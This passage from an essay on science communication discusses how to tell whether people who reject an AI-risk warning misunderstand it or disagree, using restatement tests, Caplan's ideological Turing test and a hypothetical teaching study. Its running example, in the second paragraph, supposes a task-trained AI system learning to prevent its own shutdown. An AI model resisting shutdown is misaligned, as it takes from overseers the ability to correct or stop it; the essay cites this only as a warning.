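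A speaker can check whether a listener misunderstands an argument or disagrees with it by asking the listener to restate it. If the listener restates it to the speaker's satisfaction and still rejects it, the speaker should treat the rejection as disagreement. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport recommended something similar in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), where he advised each side to state the other's case until the other accepted the wording, before criticizing it.

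For the switch-off warning, a listener might say, "You think a system trained to complete tasks could learn to prevent a shutdown, because it can't finish a task when it's off. It wouldn't need to be afraid, and nobody would have to program it to do that. I think developers will notice in time." The speaker can still dispute the last sentence, and should probably use evidence about how well developers detect such behaviour.

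| | Accepts the warning | Rejects the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Can restate the argument | Informed agreement | Informed disagreement |
| Can't restate it | May be relying on trust, or on a film | May lack a concept, distrust the speaker or not have been listening |

One weakness of the test is that a stubborn speaker may never be satisfied. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested a fix in 2011, called an ideological Turing test, in which people try to pass as believers in a view they reject. A judge who accepts the warning could read ten pairs of explanations, each with one by a believer and one by a sceptic, and try to pick out the sceptic's. A judge who was only guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so one who gets no more than five or six right has no good reason to say that the sceptics don't understand.

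Some listeners can repeat an argument but can't use it, so studies should also test whether they can apply it to a new case, such as the system that has finished designing its bridge.

Failing the test doesn't show that misunderstanding caused the rejection, either, because a listener who distrusts the speaker may not have tried to follow. To find out, a researcher would have to teach the missing concept and ask again. Suppose 100 people reject the warning and 60 of them can't restate it. After a lesson on that concept, 45 of the 60 can restate the warning, and 12 of the 60 now accept it. A matching group of 60 spends the same time with the same teacher on another subject, and four of them change their minds. Lacking the concept would then explain about eight of the 100 rejections. The real number might be higher, since 15 people didn't learn the concept, or lower, if the lesson also persuaded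 people in other ways.

Speakers should take the test too. Before deciding that a parliamentarian doesn't understand AI, a campaigner could try to state the parliamentarian's objection and ask whether the summary is right.
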